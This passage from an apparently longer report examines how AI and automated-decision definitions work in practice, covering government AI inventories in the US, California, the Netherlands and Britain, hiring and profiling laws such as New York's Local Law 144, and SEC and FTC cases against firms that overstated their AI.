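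The two positions are easier to combine than they seem. The British schedule and the EU's AI Act both start with a broad definition, which the schedule then narrows by purpose and the Act by a list of sensitive uses. Laws with this second step can share a broad definition with little drawback, and legislators can concentrate on the uses they want to regulate. A yes-or-no survey has no second step, so its definition alone determines what counts as AI. Similarly, when a law bans an AI practice that software outside the definition could carry out just as well, the definition alone determines which software the ban covers.

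Both approaches still require decisions about particular borderline methods. American insurance regulators made such a decision by specifying whether generalised linear models count as AI, and the White House budget office did so by noting that no model is too simple to count. Either solution would fit inside a shared definition, and would do more to help a bank determine whether its credit score counts as AI than another attempt to explain "infers".

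## Government lists of their own AI systems

In January 2025, California's technology department reported that no state agency used a high-risk automated system to make decisions about people. In June 2026, under the same legal definition, it listed six, including one that the state's prisons had used for at least a decade.

Public lists of AI systems, often called inventories, let people find out which ones their government uses. A system can be missing because the rules leave it out, because the agency misreads the rules or because the agency does not comply. Rewriting the definition helps only in the first case. Agencies that misread the rules need clearer guidance, and those that do not comply need someone to check their lists.

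### The US federal inventory

Federal agencies have had to publish lists of their AI use cases since an executive order of December 2020, and Congress later wrote this requirement into the Advancing American AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the detailed rules. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to list AI they were developing, testing or using, or had recently retired, and to include a use case if they were unsure. Agencies applied the definition in section 238(g) and OMB's notes on it, which leave out hand-written rules.

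Other rules exclude much more than the definition does. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit a list, and other agencies leave out AI in national security systems. An agency can also leave a use case out of the public version of its list if, for example, freedom-of-information law protects the details, but not merely to avoid embarrassment.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which rule an agency has applied. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, reports that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-recognition service, was in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 list. Even if the FBI had stopped using it, that would not explain the omission, because OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) told agencies to keep retired uses on the list and mark them as retired. The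 department may have withheld the entry lawfully, decided that it no longer met the criteria for listing, or broken the reporting rule.

### What the totals count

The published totals have grown quickly:

| Inventory | Use cases |
|---|---|
| 2023 | about 700 |
| 2024, as first published | 1,757 |
| 2024, after late submissions | 2,133 |
| 2025 | 3,611 |

The 2023 figure is approximate because it comes from Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which puts the 2025 total at five times that of 2023. Brookings also calculates that the total grew by 69% in 2025, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 105%. Both calculations are correct, but they start from different 2024 totals. Government Executive used the 1,757 use cases first published, while Brookings used the 2,133 listed after agencies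 that had missed the deadline submitted theirs. Excluding the late submissions from the 2024 total raises the growth rate by 36 percentage points.

A single agency accounts for much of the rest. NASA went from 18 use cases to 425, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Its spokeswoman said that actual use had not changed much and that NASA was now including research uses it had previously left out. Without NASA in either year, the total would have grown by about half:

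(3,611 − 425) / (2,133 − 18) − 1 = 51%

OMB changed the rule on research between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. For 2024, it generally excluded research and development, including work to devise new applications, unless the AI already influenced decisions about individuals or the agency had agreed to put it into operation. For 2025, it excluded only basic and applied research, and agencies had to list research meant to produce a particular application for their own use. A NASA prototype could therefore be missing from the 2024 inventory and appear in the 2025 one without any change to the software. NASA also mentioned feedback on its 2024 submission, so it may also have misread the old rule.

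NASA's count had fluctuated before. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) that NASA and the Commerce Department reported the most use cases in fiscal year 2022. The Energy Department's count rose in 2023 after a clarification of what counted as research, fell in 2024 and then more than quadrupled to 340.

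Another change in 2025 held the total down. OMB let agencies report 20 everyday uses of commercial AI collectively, including drafting documents, writing code and unlocking phones by face recognition. If 30 offices use a chatbot for first drafts, the agency can report that once, on a separate list. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of major agencies had given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Chatbots may be the most widespread use of AI in the government, but agencies don't have to count these everyday uses in the total of 3,611.

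The total also includes systems that were not in use. Only 1,818 use cases were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), and FedScoop reports that agencies had retired about 9%.

### Entries that were not AI

Inventories can also include too much. GAO examined the 2022 inventories of 20 agencies, which listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Most of its examples involve missing details, such as whether a system was already in use, but two inventories contained entries that the agencies later decided were not AI.

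In one of these disputes, parts of a single department disagreed over the same definition. In *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* (2024), GAO examined how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) compiled its 2022 inventory. The department's offices and agencies submitted 79 use cases. Its central technology office removed those that were sensitive, purely for research or otherwise outside the criteria, and published 21. The office compared the descriptions with section 238(g), but relied on the submitters to say whether each system was AI.

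Two of the 21 were for cybersecurity. One of them, Automated Scoring and Feedback, attached a confidence score to reports of cyber threats. After several interviews with GAO, staff at the DHS agency that ran the system said they had not built it as AI and did not consider it AI. The technology office replied that the system met the broad definition in the executive order. It was still on the public list in November 2023, four months after the staff said it was not AI.

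GAO agreed with the staff and concluded that the inventory was inaccurate. However, DHS had described the system as a "predictive model", which suggests it was fitted to data. Under OMB's later notes, whether the system counts as AI depends on whether it learned its scores from past reports or only followed rules that people had written.

### Fewer uses with the riskiest label

A change in definition can reduce what agencies must disclose about a use case that stays on the federal list. Agencies have to give details of testing, monitoring and appeals only for riskier systems that are in operation. In 2024 the riskier category covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced this category with "high-impact" AI, whose output must be "a principal basis" for a decision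 or action with significant effects.

The share of use cases in the riskier category fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, although their number rose from 351 to 445. New entries probably account for most of the fall, because few existing use cases changed category. Brookings matched more than 1,000 use cases across the two years by agency and name. Of those in the riskier category in 2024, 175 stayed there and 32 left it, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. Eight others moved into it. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

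Because of the new wording, agencies no longer have to give details for those 32. But more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some of the required information, which is a failure to comply rather than a result of the new wording. FedScoop also found that the border agency had withdrawn the high-impact label from a system for checking travellers' identity after DHS published its list, without giving a justification.

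### California's empty list

California's inventory covers only high-risk automated decision systems, which do not have to be AI. A 2023 law requires the state's technology department to list those that state agencies use, develop or propose to buy. It defines an automated decision system as a computational process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". The process must produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. A system is high-risk if the decisions it assists or replaces have "a legal or similarly significant effect", including on access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

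In the first report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), no agency declared a high-risk automated decision system. The department contacted 204 agencies, and 198 replied. The six that did not reply, including two state university campuses and the Secretary of State, failed to comply.

CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, pointed to two systems that the state's empty list left out. The prison system used COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The employment department had used software from Thomson Reuters to score unemployment claims for fraud, and at the end of 2020 it paused payments to 1.1 million people. About 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. Deirdre Mulligan, a law professor at Berkeley, was surprised that the list was empty because the law specifically mentions scores and government agencies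 use them widely. Legislative staff had estimated that assessing similar systems would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which suggests that such systems existed.

The state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, replied that his department knew only what agencies reported and that interpreting the law was up to the agencies. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* refers agencies that need help interpreting the law to their own lawyers.

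### Six systems a year later

For the second report, the technology department questioned agencies about their answers and met those that had declared a system. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six systems in use:

- COMPAS, which helps to decide what rehabilitation prisoners receive
- a risk score that predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release
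- a tool that recommends penalties for parole violations and whether to end parole
- the Thomson Reuters fraud scores for unemployment claims
- Proctorio, which flags possible cheating in university exams
- Turnitin's detector of AI-written essays

It also lists a tool in development that checks whether cannabis packaging appeals to children, and an abandoned university trial of a language model for screening job applications.

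Both systems CalMatters had named were now on the list. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the state attributed the change to a more thorough examination of the agencies' responses. That suggests some agencies had misread the law. The employment department, for example, may have left out its system because unemployment benefits are not among the six areas the law names. The word "including" makes those areas only examples, but even the 2026 report contrasts them with areas such as tax.

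Misreading is a weaker explanation for the prisons, since the law names criminal justice. The employment department had refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the fraud scores, saying that details could help criminals. So the departments may also have been unwilling to disclose their systems, though the reports don't establish this for either one.

After closer questioning, six agencies also withdrew seven systems they had first declared, including two traffic research tools, a cybersecurity service and a camera system whose automated features were switched off. The state's health-care planning agency withdrew a funding portal because the portal used no machine learning, statistical modelling, AI or data analytics to determine eligibility. The invented lender's eligibility rule would be left out for the same reason.

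Simple statistical tools count, including the risk score for released prisoners. The score uses facts such as age, gender and past convictions to place people on a scale from 1 to 5, and trained staff can calculate it by hand. Prisoners who score 5 cannot enter certain community programmes and face stricter supervision on parole. In the EU, a company could argue that such a simple formula is not AI, but that argument would make no difference in California.

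KPBS notes that the report omits Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, and the state university's contract for ChatGPT. The definition probably explains both omissions, because a general assistant that drafts documents does not normally issue a score or recommendation about a person. The law also does not cover the courts, the University of California or local governments, whatever systems they use.

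If the lender were a public agency, the two American lists would treat its systems as follows:

| System | Federal inventory | California's high-risk list |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rule | Out: people wrote all the rules | Probably out: no statistics or AI |
| Logistic regression credit score | In | In |
| Gradient-boosted fraud model | In | In |
| CV-ranking tool | In | In |
| Chatbot on trial | In, as a pilot | Probably out: it makes no decision about anyone |

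### Registers in the Netherlands and Britain

The Dutch case is unusual because an auditor counted the systems separately from the public register. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit said that 70 central government organisations had disclosed 433 AI systems to it. Only 5%, or about 22, were in the national algorithm register. The law did not yet generally require registration, so a missing entry did not necessarily mean that an organisation had broken the law or misread the definition.

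The Court also found that organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used. It warned that organisations had an incentive to rate risks low, because the EU's AI Act imposes heavier duties for high-risk systems. Where a register gives priority to high-risk systems, a low rating can also keep a system out of public view.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers algorithmic tools, which include statistical models as well as AI. Central government departments, and other central bodies that provide public services, must publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. The lender's credit score and chatbot would both need a record, but a program that only helps staff draft internal memos would not.

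The government announced in February 2024 that the standard would be compulsory for departments. By January 2025 the register held only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. Because the standard's definition is so broad, this low number suggests that departments were slow to comply. But without a separate count of the tools in use, like the Dutch one, nobody can tell how many records were missing, or how many were missing because departments thought the standard did not cover their tools.

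## Laws that apply only when a tool replaces human judgement

Several laws now apply to a tool based on the part it plays in a decision. In New York City, for example, a lender that ranks CVs with a language model may need a yearly bias audit of the tool, depending on how much weight its recruiter gives the ranking. This approach avoids most of the argument over whether logistic regression is AI, but it makes a firm's duties depend on how its staff work, which outsiders can rarely see.

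### New York's hiring law

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers tools that employers use to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. Its definition uses almost the same words as the one in California's later inventory law, so it includes scores from simple statistical models as well as AI. The law applies if an employer uses the tool's output to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making.

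The statute does not explain how much help is substantial. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, settled this in a rule in 2023. An employer falls under the law only if it does one of three things:

- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement

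In ordinary English, a ranking that counts for 40% of a decision substantially assists it. Under the rule, the answer depends on how the employer divides up the other 60%:

| Criteria | Weights | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, experience, qualifications | 40%, 30%, 30% | Yes |
| Ranking, background (experience and qualifications in equal parts) | 40%, 60% | No |

Every applicant gets the same total score in both rows, so the employer would interview the same people. An employer that gives equal weight to the ranking and one other criterion also falls outside the rule, because neither outweighs the other. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* reports that many comments at a hearing on the draft rule concerned its narrowed definition.

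The rule also limits the law to techniques in which a computer "at least in part" identifies the inputs, their relative importance and any other parameters. The law therefore does not cover a hand-written rule that rejects applicants without a degree. It probably covers a logistic regression, because the computer finds the weights, but an employer that picked every input by hand could argue that the computer must also help choose the inputs.

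An employer that the law covers may not use the tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. It must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor's main calculation compares groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's example, 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%) advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is about 0.98. If a tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race.

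According to the city's guidance, the law requires no particular action after a bad result, though discrimination law still applies. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts as a separate violation.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

The best evidence on how employers responded comes from *Null Compliance* (2024). In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as a job seeker might. The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers from a list of 511, mainly ones that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking at its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, and the researchers then checked the students' findings.

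| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures can't establish widespread disobedience. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may use one in a way it believes the law doesn't cover. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or withholding a finished audit. The students may have missed some audits posted online, and employers may have sent some notices by email. The researchers call this "null compliance" because nobody outside the firm can tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law.

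The difficulty is the denominator:

compliance rate = covered employers that posted an audit / all covered employers

Of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, 14 posted an audit. The compliance rate is therefore 5% if the law covers all 267 and 100% if it covers only those 14. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. If the other three are covered and the replies are representative, the law covers about 31 of the 267 employers and the compliance rate is 45%. That estimate rests on few replies and on the employers' own reading of the law, so it mostly shows how much the rate depends on who decides whether the law applies.

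The numerator is also uncertain. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Another told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but used them elsewhere.

At least some of the missing audits are probably breaches. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold poor results, because publishing them could help someone bring a discrimination case that would cost more than the fines, which are at most $547,500 a year. The published audits fit this explanation. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, a common rule of thumb for possible discrimination, although auditors said that many tools on the market fall short of it.

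### What the state's auditors checked

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

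This is strong evidence of weak enforcement, but it doesn't show how many employers wrongly treat themselves as exempt. All 32 companies had already posted audits, so they were among the few that had acted as if the law applied. The 17 problems concern things such as audit quality and auditor independence. To find a company that wrongly treats itself as exempt, DCWP would have to visit one that had posted no audit and work out how its recruiters use their software.

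The department has agreed to do only part of that. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to study why complaints were so rare. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Such evidence would be hard to get, because a missing audit reveals so little.

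*Null Compliance* describes the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that the department could do so and rarely did.

Enforcement may become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm says algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More inspectors would help identify employers that misapply the three-part test, but an employer that weighs its criteria as in the second row of the table above would still be exempt.

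### California moves from "facilitate" to "replace"

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) similarly narrowed its rules in public. Its draft covered technology that uses personal information to execute a decision, replace human decision-making or "substantially facilitate" it. A tool substantially facilitated a decision if its output was a key factor in a person's judgement, so a recruiter who read every CV but gave great weight to a tool's ranking would have been using a covered tool.

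Business groups opposed the draft. Among other objections, CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, said the draft conflicted with rights and exemptions in existing law. A wide test can also reach routine office work, because nearly every office decision now passes through software that sorts, scores or summarises something. The draft even gave the example of a manager using a spreadsheet to work out whom to promote.

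The agency revised the text substantially in spring 2025. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the final definition, which is now limited to technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making. The second phrase means using the output to make a decision without human involvement. Under the regulations, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes this as a carve-out for decisions with human involvement.

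The argument for the final text is that a competent reviewer is already a safeguard, and that firms will have a reason to employ one if doing so exempts them from the other duties. The argument against it is that a reviewer who sees the score first may defer to it, in which case the applicant loses the legal protection and gets little in return. The three conditions partly meet this objection, since a reviewer who approves every score without scrutiny fails the second, but the business assesses its own reviewers, as employers do in New York.

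The CPPA also removed AI from the rules, including a draft definition very close to the OECD's that used the word "infers". One member of the public warned that without the definition, companies could claim that their algorithms were "actually AI" and therefore exempt. The agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making, whether or not it is AI. The agency was right, because a company cannot exempt an algorithm by calling it AI when the definition includes all computation.

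Laws that apply only when a tool replaces human judgement can cover very simple software. National Law Review, a legal news site, says they can cover basic rule-based credit scoring, or even a spreadsheet if it replaces a person's judgement. A hand-written rule that rejects job applicants without a degree is outside New York's law because no computer chose its terms. California's law could cover the same rule because it rejects people with nobody involved. A far more complex language model could be exempt there if a recruiter checks its work.

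Businesses that already use covered technology for significant decisions, such as hiring, must comply by January 1, 2027. They will have to tell people before using it and, in many cases, let them opt out or appeal to a person.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, which took its definition of AI from the OECD, never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A presidential order of December 2025 had singled out the 2024 law and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026).

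Both versions depend on a tool's influence over a "consequential decision". The 2024 law applied to AI that made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in it. An output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome. This test was easy to meet, since almost any score that a person reads could alter their decision.

The new law applies to technology that "materially influence[s]" a consequential decision. A second article in the National Law Review explains this as playing a meaningful role in the decision. The new phrase seems to cover only the influence a tool actually has, while the old one also covered influence it might have had. If so, a tool whose score a recruiter glances at and ignores would have been covered under the old law but not under the new one.

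Lawyers generally describe the replacement law as narrower, and in most respects it is, but it covers more kinds of software. Byte Back (2026), a privacy-law blog, notes that it drops the concept of algorithmic discrimination, and the remaining duties are mainly to tell people that a tool was involved and to explain bad outcomes. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*, the law starts from any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce an output that helps to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. Under that wording, a firm no longer has to ask whether its software infers anything. The lender's eligibility rule, a borderline case under the OECD's definition, now qualifies easily.

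### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain's test comes from data-protection law, which has never depended on a definition of AI. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the rules on automated decisions. The new rules have been fully in force since February 5, 2026, and cover decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

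An organisation that makes solely automated decisions must inform the people affected, let them put their case and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act does not define "meaningful" human involvement, but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example by ranking CVs. Ministers can also make regulations that declare particular kinds of involvement meaningful or not.

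*Humans in the lead* (2026) advises that human review must be "more than a token gesture" and should also be timely and competent. LOTI, London's innovation office for local councils, wrote the report with the law firm Shoosmiths. This advice is close to the three conditions that California wrote into its regulations.

A different part of the same British Act sets a narrower definition for the intelligence services. There, a decision is entirely automated only if nobody has "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. If an official could have changed a result but never looked at it, the decision would not count as entirely automated. Under the general rule, the same official would probably not count as meaningfully involved.

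### When the score is the decision

All these tests measure how much a tool contributes to somebody's choice of whom to hire or lend to. The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency how it had calculated her score, it withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that its customers made the decisions.

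Under the EU's data-protection law, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, explains that the dispute in the SCHUFA case was over whether a credit score is a decision. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit is significant. The Court held that a score is a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German judges' description that, in practice, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

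The Court ruled this way mainly to avoid a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the ruling extends the law to companies that only supply scores and treats automated decisions as prohibited in principle, with exceptions, even if nobody objects.

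A bank might use paragraph 42 of the Commission's guidelines to keep the logistic regression that scores its loan applicants outside the AI Act, but the score could still count as an automated decision under data-protection law. This could be the case even if a loan officer read the score before deciding, as long as a low score nearly always led to a refusal.

The ruling does not bind British courts, because Britain had already left the EU, but they may take it into account. If they followed it, the new British test would become much stricter, because a person may be involved when a recruiter signs off a shortlist but nobody is involved when the software calculates a score.

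### Two recruiters with the same ranking

Suppose the lender has 200 applicants for a job in each of these places and can interview 20. The CV-ranking tool ranks all 200. One recruiter looks briefly at the top of the list and invites 19 of the top 20. Another reads all 200 CVs, consults the ranking, and invites 11 of the top 20 and nine people from further down.

| Test | Recruiter who usually follows the ranking | Recruiter who often departs from it |
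|---|---|---|
| New York, statute alone | Covered | Probably covered: the ranking still assists |
| New York, with the city's rule | Covered | Only if the ranking outweighs every other criterion |
| California, draft | Covered | Only if the ranking is a key factor |
| California, final | Covered: no real analysis | Not covered, if the recruiter has the skill and authority |
| Colorado, 2024 law | Covered | Covered: the ranking could alter the outcome |
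| Colorado, 2026 law | Covered | Probably covered |
| Britain | Safeguards apply | Safeguards probably don't apply |
| EU, after SCHUFA | The ranking is probably itself the decision | The ranking is probably not a decision |

All of these laws cover the tool when the first recruiter uses it. When the second recruiter uses it, whether it is covered depends on the law, and in New York on how much weight the recruiter gives each factor, which the recruiter may never have put into numbers. *Null Compliance* similarly notes that two employers using identical models can have different duties because they organise their hiring differently. A job seeker who applies to both cannot tell which employer has which duties.

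Few recruiters read 200 CVs, however. Suppose the second recruiter reads only the 50 that the tool ranks highest and chooses 20 of those, still including nine from outside the top 20. The recruiter often departs from the ranking among those 50, but software alone rejects the other 150 applicants. New York's rule would then apply, because the employer relied on the ranking with no other factor considered, and the city's guidance says that early screening counts. The British safeguards should also apply to those 150 people, since the test concerns the decision about each person. Nobody analysed any other information about them, which matters under California's rules. A firm that measured its recruiters' independence only by the final shortlist would miss these automated rejections.

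The first recruiter's record can also mislead in the other direction. Someone who studies every CV carefully might invite 19 of the top 20 because the tool predicts their choices well. Under the Californian and British tests, this recruiter's decisions would not be automated, but a regulator who had only the rankings and the shortlists could not distinguish them from those of a recruiter who approved the list without reading it.

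The lender could measure the ranking's influence by hiding it from the recruiter for a random half of its vacancies. If the recruiter still picks about 19 of the tool's top 20 without seeing the list, the ranking has little influence. If the overlap falls to 11, the ranking determines about eight of the 20 places.

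## Firms that change the label to suit the audience

Surveys and laws usually depend on firms to report whether they use AI, and some firms have a financial interest in the answer. American authorities have brought several cases against companies that told investors or customers about AI they did not have. There is much less evidence of firms denying that they use AI to avoid a legal duty. The most suggestive example comes from New York State, where 162 employers filed layoff notices in about a year and none ticked a box for automation.

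### Relabelling, redesign and honest doubt

Suppose the invented lender advertises "AI-powered lending" on its website but tells a European regulator that the software behind it, a logistic regression credit score, is an ordinary statistical scorecard. This is relabelling if the lender chose its words to attract customers and avoid the AI Act's duties.

Unlike a new label, a redesign changes the system itself. A bank that replaces gradient boosting with logistic regression to stay outside the Act may have the same motive as a firm that relabels its software, but it now runs a different model. Similarly, a recruiter who starts reading every CV reduces the role of a ranking tool. If the recruiter only opens each CV for a second and then follows the ranking, the tool's role is unchanged and only the record of the process differs.

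A firm can also use different labels honestly. The credit-scoring model is machine learning under the US definition in section 238(g), while paragraph 42 of the European Commission's guidelines may take it outside the AI Act. A company could therefore correctly call the same model AI in Washington and statistics in Brussels. An investigator trying to establish relabelling needs conflicting answers under one definition, or evidence that the firm knew one of its statements was misleading.

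### When a label pays

Velikodny (2026), in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, attributes AI washing to competitive pressure on firms to look technologically advanced. Whether it pays depends on what the label brings in and what it might cost:

calling a product AI pays if: extra sales or investment > probability of a penalty × penalty + cost of any duties the label brings

denying that it is AI pays if: cost of the duties avoided > probability of detection × cost of detection + lost sales

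The European figures give an idea of the second calculation. Suppose complying with the AI Act would cost the lender €250,000, which is within the range estimated for the Commission in 2021, and its turnover is €20 million, so the maximum fine of 3% is €600,000. If a regulator that found the lender out would impose this fine and make it comply as well, detection would cost €850,000. Ignoring lost sales, denial pays if the probability of detection is below:

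250,000 / 850,000 = 29%

If the fine were €100,000 instead, denying the AI label would be profitable whenever the chance of being fined was below 71%. A firm can try to benefit from both labels by telling investors that its product is AI and telling regulators that it isn't, but regulators can also read its adverts.

The formulas leave out reputation, legal fees and conscience, so they only show when a firm has a motive. They also assume that the firm knows the law covers its product. A bank that sincerely reads paragraph 42 broadly isn't hiding anything, because it believes its product falls outside the law.

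### Investment advisers, a drive-through and a shopping app

The best-documented claims of too much AI come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. In its first cases of this kind, the SEC (2024) reached settlements with two investment advisers. The table adds three later cases:

| Company | What it claimed | What the authorities found or allege | Outcome |
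|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | AI that learned from clients' data to pick investments | It lacked the AI it described | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | "First regulated AI financial advisor", with AI-driven forecasts | The claims were false | $175,000 penalty |
| Kubient | AI that detected fake views of adverts | It made up the product's results | Former chief executive in prison for a year and a day |
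| Presto | Voice AI that took orders without people | People entered most orders, and at first all of them | Order to stop violations, no fine |
| Nate | An app that shopped by itself using AI | People in call centres made the purchases | Founder charged, pleaded not guilty |

Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a separate criminal case that prosecutors described as accounting fraud, so the resulting prison sentence is not simply a punishment for AI washing.

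Presto Automation had real AI but still misled people about it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes the company's system for drive-through restaurants, which turned customers' speech into text. Until September 2022, every unit in use ran on another company's technology, which Presto called its own. Presto then introduced its own version, which showed the text to workers in places such as the Philippines and India, who typed in every order. A more advanced version, on trial from June 2023, still needed a person for about 70% of orders.

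During much of this time, Presto told investors that the product eliminated human order-taking and had a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. The rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order typed in entirely by a worker in Manila could count as having none. In December 2023, Presto put the average rate for its own technology at 85%. If Presto had counted interventions by the workers abroad, the rate would have been zero at most of those restaurants. One executive had warned colleagues in January 2023 that the "AI is doing NONE of the work".

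Presto raised about $59 million from two share offerings in the period covered by the order, though nobody knows how much it would have raised with an accurate description. The SEC considered the company's poor finances when it settled, and Presto paid no penalty. A financially weak company may therefore risk little in fines by making a false claim.

In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million by describing the app as fully automated apart from a few unusual cases. According to the indictment, the actual automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed purchases by hand. In late 2021, Saniger allegedly had engineers build bots to handle some purchases, after telling investors that Nate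 did not use bots. If those bots followed hand-written scripts, they made the app more automated but did not make the claim that it used AI more accurate.

These remain allegations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says in *The First Real Test* that Saniger's is the first such case heading for trial. The earlier companies settled, so no court has had to decide how loosely a company can use the word AI before it commits fraud.

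The cases also don't settle whether simple statistical models count as AI. The SEC could show that Delphia lacked the capabilities it described without deciding whether logistic regression is AI. If the hypothetical lender advertised its credit score as "AI-powered", it could point to two federal definitions that cover the score. The claim might lead customers to overestimate the technology, but it would be much harder to prove false than Presto's claim that nobody typed in the orders.

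### Cases about AI companies that are not about AI

Some newer actions concern false promises about money. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) describes a start-up that raised more than $5.3 million for an online marketplace for AI products. The SEC alleged that the company had no reasonable basis for its revenue projections, which reached $250 million a year, and no real waiting list of customers. The founder agreed to pay about $109,000. The charges did not concern whether the company's products contained AI.

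The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, has brought a similar mixture of cases. DLA Piper (2026) counts three on deceptive AI marketing since April 2025, against Workado, Air AI and Growth Cave. The Workado case concerned the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text, which the FTC said "did no better than a coin toss". The FTC accused Air AI mainly of misleading small businesses about growth, earnings and refunds. It obtained an $18 million judgment, but CFO Dive reports that the operators will pay only $50,000 because they cannot afford the rest.

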